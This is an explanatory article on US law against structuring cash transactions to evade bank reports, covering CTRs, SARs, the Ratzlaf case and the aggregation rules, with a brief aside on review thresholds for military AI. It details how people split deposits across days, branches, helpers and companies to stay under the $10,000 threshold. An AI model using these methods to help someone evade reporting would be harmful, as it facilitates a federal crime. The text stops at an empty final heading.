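# Structuring cash transactions to avoid reporting, the aggregation rules against it, and lessons for military AI

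## What is structuring, and why does it happen?

Structuring means arranging transactions to evade a reporting or recordkeeping requirement, usually by splitting a sum of money into parts. For example, US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the federal government. If a woman deposits $27,000 in cash all at once, her bank must file that report. To avoid this, she deposits $9,000 on Monday, $9,000 on Tuesday and $9,000 on Wednesday. The bank adds up her cash one business day at a time, and no day's total passes $10,000, so it does not file that report.

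A customer who splits up a cash deposit to avoid having it reported commits a federal crime, even if she earned every dollar lawfully. *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a letter from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that administers the reporting rules, covers deposits like these. A bank need not add together deposits of, say, $9,900 made on different business days, but they still count as structuring if the customer meant to avoid the report.

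US law deals with split transactions in two ways. An aggregation rule treats several transactions as one when a bank checks them against the reporting threshold (the amount above which the bank must file a report). The offence of structuring can also cover splits that the aggregation rule misses.

### The cash report

The reporting requirement comes from the Currency and Foreign Transactions Reporting Act of 1970. It is usually called the Bank Secrecy Act, which is slightly misleading because the law gives the government more information about what bank customers do. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Act's history in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), when it rejected a constitutional challenge to it. Congress had heard that criminals were using banks more while some larger banks were photocopying fewer checks, which left investigators without a trail. It had also heard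 a great deal about Americans hiding money in secret foreign accounts. Congress also wanted the government to receive reports of large cash deposits and withdrawals. Treasury had required such reports for nearly 30 years, but Congress thought the requirements should be more precise and detailed.

The Act left most of the detail to the Secretary of the Treasury, including the reporting threshold. According to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An equivalent threshold in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Treasury is now considering an increase, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

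The Act allowed Treasury to require reports from the bank, the customer or both, and Treasury chose the bank alone. The woman with $27,000 therefore has no filing duty to break, but she can arrange her deposits so that the bank's duty never arises. Congress made doing so a separate crime in 1986.

A bank files a currency transaction report, or CTR, for any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other payment of more than $10,000 in coins or paper money. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, sets out what the report must contain. The bank must record the name and address of the person at the counter, check them against a document such as a driver's license, and record the document's number. Writing "known customer" instead is not enough. If that person is acting for someone else, the bank also records the other party's identity, account number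 and taxpayer number. It has 15 calendar days to file the report electronically and must keep a copy for five years. Some customers are exempt, including businesses that meet certain criteria.

None of this implies that the customer has done anything wrong. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers*, a leaflet on why banks ask for identification, explains that there is no general ban on handling large amounts of cash and that the bank must file a report whatever the reason for the transaction.

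### FinCEN and the suspicion report

FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that writes the reporting rules and receives the reports. Freis (2012), in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr*, a speech he gave as the bureau's director, described it as a bridge between the financial industry and law enforcement agencies, which used to keep unconnected databases. Treasury created it as an office in 1990, and Congress made it a bureau by statute in 2001. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 financial institutions and other filers send it reports, and 464 federal, state and local agencies can search them with the bureau's own tool. Users ran more than 63.9 million searches that fiscal year, most of them through other federal systems with a direct connection to the data.

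FinCEN also receives suspicious activity reports, or SARs. A CTR depends on whether the cash comes to more than $10,000, while a SAR depends on somebody's judgement. FinCEN (2025), answering banks' questions jointly with the banking regulators, restated that a bank must file a SAR if a transaction involves or adds up to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, among other things, the customer designed it to evade a reporting requirement. A customer can move far more than $5,000 every week without giving the bank any reason to file.

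SARs are newer than CTRs. A 1992 law provided for them, and banks began filing them in April 1996. Before that, as Freis recounted, a bank with suspicions mailed copies of a criminal referral form to its regulators and to law enforcement agencies, and could also tick a box on a CTR to mark it as suspicious. When FinCEN proposed the new system, Treasury said it wanted to move from "the mechanical reporting of millions of large currency transactions" to fewer reports that mattered more.

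Financial institutions still file the mechanical reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* counts 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs. Roughly a quarter of those SARs, 1.25 million, listed structuring as a suspected activity. That figure measures how often institutions suspected structuring, not how often customers did it.

The woman with $27,000 triggers no CTR with her three deposits. They may well lead the bank to file a SAR, though, since together they exceed $5,000 and somebody at the bank may wonder why she deposited the same amount three days in a row. The SAR would say that the bank suspected her of avoiding a CTR, which is probably worse for her than a CTR.

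### Why a known threshold invites splitting

Under a fixed threshold, a tiny difference in the amount can decide whether a bank must file a report. A cash deposit of exactly $10,000 produces no CTR, while a deposit of $10,001 produces one that puts the customer's name, address and identification number in a federal database. Anyone who wants to stay out of that database can seemingly do so by splitting the cash between two trips to the bank. The threshold is easy to learn, because Treasury could hardly keep it secret when hundreds of thousands of businesses must apply it, and FinCEN prints it in a leaflet for customers.

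People were splitting sums to stay under official thresholds long before 1970. *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on structuring, describes an 1862 stamp duty of two cents on bank checks of $20 or more. A careful person who owed $20 wrote two $10 checks and paid no duty, and in 1873 the Court found nothing illegal in this. The 1994 opinion also notes that many taxpayers gave $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day, because gifts of up to $10,000 per recipient per year were then exempt from gift tax reporting. This was also lawful. Splitting a sum to stay under a threshold is often just sensible planning, and cash reporting is unusual in that Congress made the splitting itself a crime.

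The same incentive exists wherever an organisation examines large transactions or requests but lets small ones through unexamined. If an armed force let an AI system grant small requests by itself but sent large ones to an officer, it would create a review threshold, meaning a size or kind of request above which a person or office must review the request before it goes ahead. Anyone who found the review slow or unwelcome would have a reason to split a large request into smaller ones.

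### The three choices in every countermeasure

The obvious remedy is to add the pieces back together, but the rule-maker must first decide what to count, over what period, and across which people. For CTRs, FFIEC tells banks in its examiners' manual to treat multiple *currency* transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in cash in or cash out during any *one business day* and the bank knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person".

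Because only currency counts, a bank files a CTR for $27,000 in banknotes but not for a $27,000 check. This also gives customers a way to avoid the bank's report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, the manual's section on structuring, points out that a customer may convert the cash into money orders or similar instruments elsewhere and bring those to the bank, which then never sees the cash.

The period, or aggregation window, determines whether the three $9,000 deposits in the example exceed the threshold. With a window of one business day, there are three totals of $9,000, all below the threshold. If the bank used a rolling window of seven days that moved forward with each new deposit, the total would reach $18,000 on Tuesday and $27,000 on Wednesday. Similarly, the year-end gifts worked because the count went back to zero when the new tax year began.

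Using several people to make the deposits is known as "smurfing". Suppose the woman gives $9,000 each to two friends, and all three go to the bank on Monday to deposit $9,000. The daily total for each depositor is again $9,000. The dissenting justices in *Ratzlaf* described a small instance of smurfing, in which a gambler with a large casino debt gave three people cash to buy cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The CTR rule covers the friends' deposits because they are acting on the woman's behalf, but only if the bank knows that they are. Deciding that transactions by different people belong to one actor or one plan is called linking, and a bank can't do it by changing the threshold or the window.

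Treasury has made these choices differently for different reports, so someone who knows only the $10,000 threshold they share knows little about any one of them. The glossary in FinCEN's review shows how the rules differ. Travelers must report currency and certain other monetary instruments if the total they carry across the border exceeds $10,000. A shop or car dealer must report receiving more than $10,000 in cash, whether in one transaction or in related ones. Americans with foreign bank accounts must report them if their combined balance exceeds $10,000 at any time in the calendar year.

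A broader rule catches more splitting, but it also catches more people who haven't split anything. For example, a grocer who deposits $4,000 in cash a day would pass $10,000 in any three-day window.

### Three cases that look alike

Suppose three customers each deposit $9,000 in cash every day from Monday to Wednesday. The bank's ledger shows identical entries for all three, apart from the names. One customer owns a restaurant and is banking each day's takings. Another has sold some family jewellery for cash and is splitting the proceeds to avoid a report. The third is splitting the proceeds of drug sales, also to avoid a report.

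Some people, like the restaurant owner, deposit small sums by chance or business habit. In *Appendix G*, regulators give the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. They advise the bank not to assume structuring, and say it may need to look at the account's history and what else it knows about the customer. FinCEN went a little further in its 2025 answers, saying that amounts at or near $10,000 are not enough on their own to require a SAR.

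Some people split lawful money to avoid a report, and three of the four examples in FinCEN's leaflet mention no crime besides the structuring. A man sells his truck for $15,000 and deposits $7,500 in the morning and $7,500 later the same day with a different employee, hoping to avoid the report. A woman who needs $18,000 for her wood-carving business cashes a $9,000 check on each of two days. A married couple sell a vehicle for $15,000 and each deposit part of the cash, using two accounts. The leaflet doesn't explain why they wanted to avoid the report, but *Ratzlaf* suggests some motives. A small business owner might want to lower her risk of a tax audit. Other people fear that burglars will hear about the cash, or want to hide it from a former spouse. The majority wrote that structuring "is not inevitably nefarious". The four dissenters thought that splitting tens of thousands of dollars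 to get around a bank's reporting duty was hardly innocuous.

Congress was mainly targeting criminal money. FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* defines money laundering as the process of making illegal proceeds appear legal, which typically begins with getting them into the financial system unnoticed. The CTR makes this step harder for a criminal with a lot of cash. According to FFIEC, a laundering scheme that starts with cash will probably involve some structuring, unless the launderer smuggles the money out of the country or mixes it with the deposits of an honest business. In the remaining example in FinCEN's leaflet, a man called Bob wires $24,000 from illegal activities, paying in cash, $6,000 at a time, and sometimes skipping a day.

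The jewellery seller and the drug dealer have both committed structuring, but the restaurant owner has not, because the offence depends on why a person splits the cash, regardless of where it came from. The bank's ledger records amounts, dates, accounts and names, but not purpose, so the bank has to guess why a customer deposited $9,000 and not $27,000.

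## What must be proved to convict someone of structuring?

To convict a bank customer of structuring, prosecutors must prove that she split up her cash, that she knew banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and that she was trying to prevent such a report. They don't have to prove that she knew structuring was a crime, or that the money was connected to any other wrongdoing. Courts and Congress argued over this test for more than a decade before it took its present form in 1994.

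### Before 1986

The Bank Secrecy Act did not originally mention splitting cash transactions, and since only the bank had to file a CTR, a customer who split her cash had apparently breached no duty. Prosecutors therefore relied on two general criminal statutes. One covers people who hide a material fact from a federal agency by a "trick, scheme, or device", and the other covers people who wilfully get someone else to do what would be a crime. They argued that the customer had used the bank to hide the cash from Treasury.

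The federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, disagreed about the theory. As the Supreme Court recounted in *Ratzlaf*, the defendant in *United States v. Tobon-Builes* (1983) had spent about $185,200 in cash on some 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000, using several names, some of them false. He argued that he could not be guilty of concealing anything because he had no duty to report his transactions. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, rejected this argument because he had known about the banks' duty to report and had split the cash to stop them from carrying it out.

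Two years later, the First Circuit (1985) reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Anzalone*. Anzalone had bought three checks totaling more than $25,000 on one day in November 1980, and nine more totaling $75,000 by December 1. No check was for more than $10,000. The court would not hold a customer criminally liable for avoiding a report that he had no duty to make. The Ninth Circuit ruled for the customer in *United States v. Varbel* (1986), and the Eleventh Circuit itself did so that year in *United States v. Denemark*. Splitting up cash might therefore be a crime in Florida but not in Massachusetts.

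### The 1986 statute

The Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to codify *Tobon-Builes* and override the three decisions that had gone the other way. In October 1986 Congress made structuring a crime in its own right. The provision, 31 U.S.C. 5324, is headed *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It forbids three kinds of conduct, but only if the person acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements.

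A customer must not cause a bank to omit a report, or try to. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *United States v. Zayas* (2025) that this applies only when the bank had a legal duty to file one. Matthew Zayas had received $25,000 by wire from an 87-year-old woman after a caller tricked her into believing her grandson needed the money. In less than a day, he withdrew almost all of it in cash at three Wells Fargo branches: $8,000 on December 19, 2018, then $8,100 and $8,500 on December 20. The December 20 withdrawals totaled $16,600, and the bank knew Zayas had made both, so it had to file a CTR. A jury acquitted him of money laundering but convicted him of causing the bank not to file, or attempting to.

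A customer also may not cause a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement. Suppose the woman with $27,000 deposited it all at once but falsely told the teller that it belonged to her brother. The bank would file its CTR on time, but the report would name the wrong person.

The statute also forbids structuring a transaction, helping someone else do so, and attempting either. This covers customers whose transactions never trigger the bank's duty to report. Under the reasoning in *Zayas*, the woman who spreads her $27,000 over three days is guilty of structuring, but not of causing the bank to fail to file a report, because none was required. If she made all three deposits on Monday and the bank knew, it would have to file, and she would fall under the same prohibition as Zayas. Some courts call the three-day version "perfect structuring" and the one-day version "imperfect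 structuring".

Friends who make deposits for the customer can be guilty of helping if they too want to prevent the report. In *Ratzlaf*, prosecutors charged the gambler's wife and the casino employee who went with him to the banks.

Congress has since extended the section beyond CTRs. It now covers people who split a cash payment to a car dealer, or the cash they carry across the border, to avoid the required reports. It also covers people who split transactions to avoid some records that a business must keep but doesn't have to send to anyone. The IRS's *Structuring* (2025), a manual for its examiners, includes among these requirements the rule that a bank must identify anyone who buys a money order or cashier's check with $3,000 or more in cash. A customer who splits a $5,000 purchase to avoid showing identification can therefore break the law without coming near $10,000.

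### A definition without a window

Section 5324 does not define structuring. The Department of the Treasury added a definition to its regulations in 1989, and the current wording is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It refers only to CTRs, because, as FFIEC notes, Treasury wrote it before Congress extended the ban to other records. Most of its phrases deal with a particular way around the bank's daily count:

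- The person may act "alone, or in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons". Sharing the cash among friends does not help.
- She conducts or attempts "one or more transactions in currency". One may be enough, for example if she has $15,000, deposits $9,900 and keeps the rest at home so that the bank will not file a report.
- The transactions may be "in any amount". The pieces can be as small as she likes, but the sum behind them must exceed $10,000. Otherwise there would be no report to evade, as the Eleventh Circuit pointed out in *United States v. Lang* (2013). The Senate committee had given the example of someone who splits $2,000 into four transactions of $500, which is no offence.
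- They may take place "at one or more financial institutions". Three banks may each receive $9,000 on the same day, and none of them will have a reportable total.
- They may take place "on one or more days", so waiting until the next business day makes no difference.
- She may do all this "in any manner". The regulation mentions breaking up a single sum of more than $10,000, but says that other methods count too.
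- She must act "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements.

Only the last phrase narrows the definition much. Without it, almost everyone who uses cash at a bank would be structuring, because the rest of the definition covers cash transactions of any amount on any day.

The offence depends on the customer's purpose and has no fixed time window. Two deposits a month apart are structuring if the customer separated them to avoid a CTR. Under a rule with a fixed window, a customer who knew when the window ended could avoid the rule by waiting.

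The disadvantage is that purpose takes much longer to establish. A bank's computer can add up a day's cash immediately, but somebody has to investigate why a customer split it, usually after the money has moved. The definition therefore lets prosecutors charge structuring without requiring banks to file more CTRs. The IRS manual says Treasury did not intend it to expand banks' reporting duties.

### *Ratzlaf v. United States*

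The 1986 statute left open whether a customer had to know that structuring was illegal. The case that settled the question began on October 20, 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. The casino gave him a week to pay. He came back with $100,000 in cash and, according to the dissenting justices, said he did not want any written report. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments over $10,000 but could take a cashier's check for the whole debt without reporting it. The casino then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks.

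The banks told Ratzlaf that they also had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000. He bought cashier's checks for $9,500 each from different banks. At some banks, he and his wife asked for one check each, but cancelled when staff said that buying two would require a report. He paid off $76,000 of his debt in this way.

Ratzlaf admitted that he had split the cash to avoid the banks' reports, but he argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that prosecutors did not have to prove this, the jury convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. In January 1994 the Supreme Court reversed it by five votes to four.

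Justice Ginsburg's majority opinion depended on the meaning of "willfully". The penalty for violating section 5324 then came from a neighbouring section, which punished anyone "willfully violating" any of the Act's reporting provisions. Section 5324 already required a purpose of evading a report, so "willfully" would add nothing unless prosecutors had to prove something more. Ginsburg concluded that they had to prove the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful. She thought that appeals courts had read the word this way when applying it to the Act's other reports, and that courts should resolve any doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

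The government replied that ordinary people do not structure innocently. Ginsburg answered with the example of a small business owner who knows that the IRS can see CTRs. To lower her risk of an audit, she takes $9,500 in cash to the bank twice a week instead of taking more than $10,000 once a week. The government's lawyer agreed at the hearing that prosecutors could charge her. Ginsburg also noted that Treasury had proposed in 1988 to make banks tell their cash customers about the ban on structuring, but withdrew the proposal the next year. Ratzlaf had heard about the reports from the casino and the banks, but no rule required them to tell him about the ban.

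Justice Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, argued that ignorance of the law is not normally a defence, and that "willfully" in criminal law usually means only that a person knows what he is doing. Ten appeals courts had read section 5324 this way, and only the First Circuit had disagreed. Congress had also meant to adopt *Tobon-Builes*, where it was enough that the defendant knew about the reports and tried to prevent them. Blackmun doubted that the law would reach Ginsburg's business owner if she had legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits. This does not really answer the example, because she goes to the bank twice a week to avoid a report.

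Blackmun's argument about the practical effect was stronger. Anyone who structures transactions must already know about the reporting requirement, but may not know that structuring is illegal. Blackmun expected that prosecutors would rarely be able to prove this knowledge. Ginsburg thought that juries could infer it from what the defendant did.

Both turned out to be partly right. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors, the government had to drop many pending cases because its agents had not looked for evidence that the defendants knew of the ban. People who had already been convicted filed large numbers of petitions. But in *United States v. Simon* (1996), the Second Circuit upheld a conviction under Ginsburg's test. Simon, a stockbroker, had made 14 deposits totalling more than $130,000 in about a week, and the judges thought a jury could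 infer from such extensive efforts that he knew they were illegal.

### What Congress changed

Blackmun ended his dissent by saying that Congress would have to try again, and it did so within nine months. An amendment that took effect on September 23, 1994 gave section 5324 its own penalty clause, without the word "willfully". The Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* for juries says that prosecutors now need only prove that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements.

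In *United States v. MacPherson* (2005), the Second Circuit listed three elements. The defendant must have engaged in structuring, known that the bank had a legal duty to report cash transactions above $10,000, and intended to evade that requirement. The business owner in Ginsburg's example meets all three, so she would be guilty today even if she had never heard of structuring.

### How juries infer purpose

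Juries usually have to infer a customer's purpose from the transactions and their context, because customers seldom say why they are splitting their cash. In *Zayas*, no deposit or withdrawal on the defendant's account had ever exceeded $1,500 before the $25,000 arrived. He then emptied the account within a day, in three withdrawals just below the reporting threshold.

William MacPherson's pattern was even clearer. He was a New York City police officer who also owned rental property, and he deposited $258,100 in cash between September 2000 and January 2001. He made 32 deposits at three banks, none over $10,000, and 23 of them were between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he deposited $9,000 at each of the three banks. Prosecutors did not allege that the money came from crime. They suggested that he had been hiding it from someone who was suing him over an injury at one of his properties, and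 that he started depositing it once he had settled the case.

There was no direct evidence that MacPherson knew about CTRs, and the trial judge threw out the jury's guilty verdict. The Second Circuit restored it. MacPherson already had a quarter of a million dollars in cash and could have deposited it all at once, and the judges thought a jury could infer that he had gone to so much trouble to avoid reports. The four CTRs his bank had filed on his earlier withdrawals also helped the prosecution. A manager testified that she normally filled in the form with the customer sitting across the desk. Prosecutors did not have to explain why he wanted to avoid another report, because motive is not an element of the crime.

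In *United States v. Taylor* (2016), the Second Circuit reversed seven structuring convictions. Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo that dealt mostly in cash. On each of seven days over twenty months, he divided more than $10,000 into two or three deposits. But he usually gave them all to the same teller within minutes, and the credit union's policy was to add such deposits together and file a CTR. During the same period he made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000, two of them for $10,100. Prosecutors offered no other evidence of his intent, and the court concluded that no rational jury could find a pattern of evasion.

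The same jury had convicted Taylor of conspiring to distribute cocaine, and that conviction stood. Taylor was still not guilty of structuring, while MacPherson, a police officer whose money was apparently lawful, was guilty. MacPherson had put up with a great deal of inconvenience that made sense only as a way to avoid reports. Taylor's deposits were irregular, and someone who wanted to avoid a CTR would have been unlikely to hand them to one teller together.

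Sometimes a customer reveals his intent by changing a transaction. FinCEN's *Judge Rules Defendant Guilty of Structuring, No Connection* describes a man who gave a teller two stacks of $10,000, one for his personal account and one for his business. When the teller started to prepare a CTR, he took back $100 from each stack. But changing a transaction doesn't always prove intent. The opinion in *MacPherson* discusses an earlier case, *United States v. Baydoun* (1993), in which a customer tried to deposit $16,700 and the teller told him this would require a form. He deposited $3,000 and brought in the rest over the next two days. The Sixth Circuit found no evidence that he meant to hide anything from the government, because the teller had not told him that the form was a CTR.

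### Counting the offences, and the penalties

A customer who splits one sum into ten deposits commits one offence. In *Lang*, prosecutors wrongly charged each of 85 checks, all for less than $10,000, as a separate crime, and a jury convicted Jerry Lang on 70 of the counts. On appeal, the prosecutors argued that he had received 21 payments of more than $10,000, had them broken up into smaller checks, and cashed those separately. The Eleventh Circuit said the prosecutors should have charged the larger payments. Cashing a single check for less than $10,000 cannot be structuring by itself, so no count described a crime, and the court ordered the whole indictment dismissed.

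Two other appeals courts had already counted this way, each finding a single act of structuring. The Seventh Circuit defendant had divided $81,500 into ten deposits. The Tenth Circuit defendant had paid his mortgage lender $24,000 in cash, in instalments of $9,000, $9,000 and $6,000.

When the money comes in gradually, it is harder to say what the customer split. Defendants have argued that the government must prove a "cash hoard", a pile of more than $10,000 that existed before they started making deposits. *United States v. Sperrazza* (Linn, 2016), a lawyer's comment on a case against an anesthesiologist, reports that a line of appeals courts has rejected this argument. Under the defendants' rule, a business owner could escape liability by going to the bank before her takings reached $10,000.

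The maximum sentence for structuring is five years in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum rises to ten years, with twice the usual maximum fine, if the person structures while breaking another federal law or as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. Prosecutors charged Lang with this aggravated form in an indictment that listed no crime except structuring. On their reading, someone who splits enough lawful cash could face the longer sentence. They also asked the court to take $636,529.61 from him.

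### Lawful money

The best-known person convicted of structuring his own money is probably Dennis Hastert, Speaker of the House of Representatives from 1999 to 2007. According to his 2015 indictment, he had promised $3.5 million to a man he had wronged years earlier, partly to keep the matter secret. At first he withdrew $50,000 at a time. After bank staff asked him about this in 2012, he switched to withdrawals of less than $10,000 and took out about $952,000 in at least 106 of them. Prosecutors later said he had sexually abused boys while he was a school wrestling coach, but it was too late to charge him with that. He pleaded guilty to structuring, and in 2016 a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison.

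Prosecutors do not need to prove that a defendant had something terrible to hide, as Hastert did. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a man whom a jury convicted over two transactions on a single day, without any claim that the cash came from crime. In *MacPherson*, the judges declined to limit the offence to criminal proceeds because section 5324 does not mention where the money came from or why the customer wants to avoid a report.

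There is good reason not to require proof that the cash was criminal. If prosecutors needed that proof to punish evasion, they would first have to find out what the report was supposed to help them find out. Customers would also be free to decide whether their reasons for privacy were good enough. Ginsburg had offered tax planning as a lawful comparison. Blackmun replied that Congress expects people to plan around tax thresholds, but someone who evades a CTR deprives the government of all the information it was meant to provide.

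When Ginsburg objected that structuring is "not inevitably nefarious," she accepted that Congress could punish people who did not know about the ban, and said only that it had not yet done so. The 1994 amendment settled that legal question, but convicting the business owner in her example is still troubling. The owner earned her money honestly and kept the government from receiving a report about it, and she could go to prison for up to five years. So could someone who splits a deposit because he is afraid of burglars.

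The offence is easier to defend than its penalties. It has to cover lawful money for CTRs to be of much use, but that is no reason for a nervous saver to face the same maximum sentence as a money launderer's courier. It would also be fairer if every customer who is told about the report were also told about the ban on structuring. FinCEN's leaflet does this, but only for customers who receive and read it.

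## Which transactions must be added together?

A bank must add together the cash transactions at all its US branches on one business day if it knows they were made by or for the same person. It totals cash coming in and cash going out separately, and files a CTR if either total exceeds $10,000. Treasury introduced this requirement in 1987, the year after Congress made structuring a crime. According to GAO, it was meant to deal with customers who split their transactions. The current text, in the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, has only two paragraphs, but FinCEN has had to explain most of their phrases.

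### Branches and agents

The first paragraph treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution. Suppose the woman with $27,000 deposits $6,000 of it at a downtown branch in the morning and $5,000 at a suburban branch in the afternoon. Each teller has taken less than $10,000, but the bank has taken $11,000, and it must file a CTR if it knows she made both deposits. Branches abroad do not count, but offices that keep the records of domestic branches do, even if those offices are abroad.

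Cash taken in by a company's agents also counts toward the total. In 2003 FinCEN ruled on a customer who gave $7,000 in cash to one agent of a money transmitter and $7,000 to another on the same day, to be wired to the same person. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both, so it had to file a CTR on the $14,000. FinCEN added that the company would have had to file even if the money had gone to two different people, because the report concerned the cash coming in. If one recipient then collected the $14,000 in cash, that would require a separate report.

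Each institution adds together only the transactions it handles itself. On the days when William MacPherson, the police officer, used three banks, each bank could count only the $9,000 it handled.

### The same person

The phrase "by or on behalf of any person" means that a bank adds up the same cash in two ways. It totals everything one individual brings in, even for other people's accounts, and everything brought in for one customer, even by several people.

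FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives an example of the first. An employee deposits $5,000 in his own account and, later the same business day, $6,000 in his employer's account. Neither account received more than $10,000, and the employer may know nothing about the employee's savings. If the bank knows that the same man made both deposits, it must still file a CTR for $11,000 covering both him and his employer.

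In its answers to common questions about CTRs, FinCEN (2019) gives the example of two people who deposit $7,000 and $5,000 in cash into a restaurant's account on the same day, so the restaurant's total is $12,000. With a joint account, the bank presumes that every deposit is for all the holders, since any of them could spend the money. If a husband deposits $5,000 into their joint account and his wife deposits $7,000, the bank fills in four sections of the form, because each spouse both made a deposit and benefited from one.

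These rules work well when the cash ends up in one account. If the woman's two friends each pay $9,000 into her account on the day she deposits $9,000 herself, the bank's computer will find the $27,000 total using only the account number. But if the friends use their own accounts, the bank needs other evidence that the deposits are connected.

### Cash in and cash out

A bank never adds deposits to withdrawals. A customer who deposits $7,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day has handled $13,000 in cash, but neither total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no currency transaction report.

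The bank also may not subtract cash withdrawals from cash deposits. FinCEN's filing instructions, *Bank Secrecy Act Currency Transaction Report (BSA-CTR)* (2017), describe a customer who deposits $11,000 in his savings account and withdraws $3,000 from his checking account on the same day. The bank reports $11,000, even though his combined balance rose by only $8,000. If banks could report the difference, a drug dealer could deposit $50,000 in small bills, withdraw $45,000 in large ones, and appear to have deposited only $5,000.

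Currency exchange is the only kind of transaction that counts toward both totals. In another of FinCEN's examples, a customer deposits $6,000, withdraws $4,000 and exchanges $5,000 for euros. He gave the bank $11,000 in cash and received the equivalent of $9,000, so only the first total goes on the report.

### One business day

A bank's business day is the day on which it normally posts transactions to its customers' accounts, and it may end in the middle of the afternoon rather than at midnight. Casinos use the gaming day by which they keep their books, and other financial institutions use the calendar day.

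Deposits made at night, at a weekend or on a holiday count as part of the next business day. For example, a grocer whose bank is closed at weekends drops $4,000 into its night safe on Friday evening and another $4,000 on Saturday, then deposits $4,000 at the counter on Monday. All three deposits count as Monday's, so the bank must file a CTR for $12,000. If she made the same deposits at the counter on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, the bank would not have to file, because each day's total would be $4,000.

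Someone who knows the cut-off can also use it to separate two deposits. Treasury gave an example in a January 1989 notice, reprinted with the Office of Regulatory Activities' bulletin for savings institutions, *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* (1989). A customer makes one deposit before the bank's business day changes at 2 p.m. and another after it, so the bank posts them to different days and does not add them together.

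Waiting until the next day has the same effect, as with the woman's three deposits of $9,000. Another customer in Treasury's notice deposits $8,000 a day from Monday to Thursday, then wires the $32,000 out of the country on Friday. None of this requires a CTR, because his daily deposits are too small and the wire isn't cash. Treasury nevertheless listed both customers' behavior as characteristic of people who structure.

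### What the bank knows

A bank must add transactions together only if it "has knowledge" that they belong to the same person. FinCEN's *How should a financial institution complete a CTR* (1992) defines knowledge as what a partner, director, officer or employee knows, or what any existing system at the bank, manual or automated, allows it to add up. The bank can gain this knowledge after the customer has left the counter. In one example, an internal auditor reads a list of the previous day's cash transactions and finds five deposits to a department store's account, made at three offices and totaling $25,000. The bank must then file a report because the auditor's discovery counts as the bank's knowledge.

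The word "existing" matters. A 2001 FinCEN ruling concerned two banks owned by the same holding company. Bank B accepted cash for customers of Bank A but processed it by hand, outside Bank A's electronic system. FinCEN said Bank A had to count these deposits only to the extent that it knew about them. Taken alone, this ruling would reward a bank for keeping poor records.

The knowledge requirement mainly protects a bank whose customer has fooled it, and is much less use to a bank that has not tried to find out. Treasury's notice treats a bank as knowing something if it has become suspicious and then deliberately avoids asking questions. FFIEC also tells examiners that management must make sure the bank's systems or practices add up cash throughout the bank, and suggests that a senior manager approve any staff decision to override the computer's total.

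### Several businesses with one owner

A company counts as a separate person. Treasury explained in 1989 that when somebody deposits cash for a corporation, the bank reports the corporation and not its stockholders. Someone who takes in $18,000 a day could therefore try to avoid a report by setting up two companies and having an employee of each deposit $9,000.

FinCEN first dealt with common ownership in a 2001 ruling on three businesses that sold and serviced ATMs and had the same main owner. Each business had its own tax number and bank account, and its own employee made its cash withdrawals. But when one business's account ran short, its cash came out of the others' accounts, and one account paid the wages for all three. FinCEN said that common ownership alone was not enough reason to add businesses' transactions together. But it concluded that these three were not really operating separately,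 so the bank had to treat their withdrawals as one person's.

The 2012 guidance turned this into a general test. Banks should presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner, unless the facts show otherwise. FinCEN's examples of facts that can rebut the presumption include businesses sharing both staff and premises, businesses' accounts repeatedly paying each other's expenses, and business accounts repeatedly paying the owner's personal bills. A bank judges whether businesses are independent from what it learns in the ordinary course of business, and FinCEN says there are "no universal rules".

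In FinCEN's example, Company A and Company B have the same owner and address and continually mix their funds. An employee of Company A deposits $6,000, and on the same day an employee of Company B deposits $5,000. The bank has already decided that the companies are not independent, so it files a CTR for $11,000. If it had decided that they were independent, it should not have added the deposits together. Either way, the decision also applies to later transactions, so the bank's staff judge the businesses once and the computer can apply that judgement to each day's cash.

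The presumption of independence makes no difference if the owner brings in the cash himself. He is one person making both deposits, so the bank must add them together even if the companies have nothing else in common.

The test is reasonable for honest businesses, because it would be odd to combine the takings of a bakery and a car wash merely because the same family owns both. It is weaker against an owner who keeps his companies' staff, premises and accounts apart in order to split his cash, because he will satisfy the presumption too. FFIEC says a bank should consider filing a SAR if what it knows about a company's owners helps it see that certain transactions had no apparent purpose except to avoid a CTR. This requires the bank to judge purpose, which the daily total was supposed to make unnecessary.

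### What banks find unclear

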